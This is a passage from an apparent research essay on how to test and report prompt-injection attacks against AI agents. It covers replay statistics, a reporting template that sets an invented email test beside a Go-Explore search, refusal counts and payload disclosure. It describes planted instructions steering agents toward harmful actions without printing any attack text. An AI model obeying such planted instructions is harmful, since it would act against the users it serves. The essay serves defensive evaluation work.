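Checking findings needs its own share of the budget, because a poor scorer may flag mostly false successes and a second, independent judge costs money. If that money runs out, Noumi and colleagues recommend recording the remaining cases as "unscoreable" rather than as failed attacks.

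The team should then replay each surviving attack with and without the planted instruction. If the harmful action occurs in six of 20 replays with the instruction and in none of 20 without it, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The original success should not count as a replay, because the team selected the text for having succeeded.

A few failed replays don't prove that an attack was a false alarm. A text that works 10% of the time would fail five replays in a row 59% of the time. In 25 tries, the number CAISI gave each attack in its government tests, the same text would work at least once 93% of the time.

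Teams also need to avoid counting one weakness many times. Klees and colleagues applied developers' fixes to a program one by one and found that nine of them stopped all 57,142 crashes that a common method had counted as unique. A team could likewise group successful injections by which change to the agent stops them. This works best for narrow changes, such as removing a tool permission, because a broad change, such as retraining the model, may stop unrelated attacks at once.

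### A reporting template

The table uses the same template for the email test and the runtime experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, which compared Go-Explore searches of three lengths. In the invented email results, the search finds a successful attack in three of the 20 scenarios, after 35, 140 and 410 attempts.

| Item | Email test (invented) | Go-Explore runtime experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detect an attack that works once in 200 attempts | Longer searches bring more refusals, not discoveries |
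| Units | 13,300 attempts started, 222 hours of searching, about 120 million tokens, $325 | 20, 60 and 150 seconds |
| Attempts per scenario | 600 that reached the target | Not recorded; two tool calls in total |
| Runs and seeds | 12 per scenario, all seeds listed | One per length, all with seed 42 |
| Attacker and its training | Named model and version, no extra training, sees the agent's replies | Search program that varied user messages; planted texts stayed fixed |
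| Refusals by kind | Attacker model 10%, target 40%, filters 0% | Not recorded |
| Safeguards active | None beyond the model's own training | Guardrail off |
| Discovery curve | 1, 2 and 3 scenarios broken within 50, 200 and 600 attempts | 0, 0 and 1 findings at the three lengths |
| Verified successes | 3 scenarios, 20 replays each with and without the planted text | 0 |
| Null results | 17 scenarios, each below 0.5% per attempt if attempts are independent, or below 22% per run | One empty run leaves open any chance up to 95% |

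The most serious omissions from the published experiment are the attempts and refusals. Listing refusals keeps readers from misreading a score of zero. For example, Kassianik and colleagues scored Claude Fable 5 at 0% on hacking challenges but also reported that it had refused all 117 attempts.

The report should also define success. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to the chat model Llama 2 7B 100 times, without any jailbreak. Counting responses without typical refusal phrases as successes gave a success rate of 100%, while having a language model judge them by stricter criteria gave 50%. They recommend stating the success criteria, matching the number of responses, validating the judge and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated tries.

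### Cost and secrecy

Many teams may be unable to afford a search of this size when each attempt costs much more than the email test's 2.6 cents. If an agent worked on long coding tasks at $5 per attempt, the same 12,000 attempts would cost $60,000. A team with $1,000 could make 200 attempts. If none succeeded, the result would still be useful, but it would support only the claim that the average success rate is below about 1.5%.

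Kaur argues that when failures are too rare for any realistic budget, evaluators should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. For an agent, that evidence might be a program outside the model that blocks any payment the user hasn't approved.

The other objection is that detailed reports help attackers. The template doesn't require publishing any attack text, and Noumi and colleagues show that a paper can describe failure rates and testing methods while withholding attack payloads. Some details could still help an attacker, such as which scenario broke most easily or which safeguards were off. The team can fix those weaknesses first and publish the scenario-level results later. Software researchers already delay details like this. Of the 339 officially numbered vulnerabilities that Schloegel and colleagues checked, 26% were still hidden from the public.

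Withholding the attack texts makes results harder to check. Schloegel and colleagues could not fully reproduce claims from eight fuzzing papers, even with access to the research code. A company could give the texts and full logs to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and publish the counts, the curve and the evaluator's verdict.
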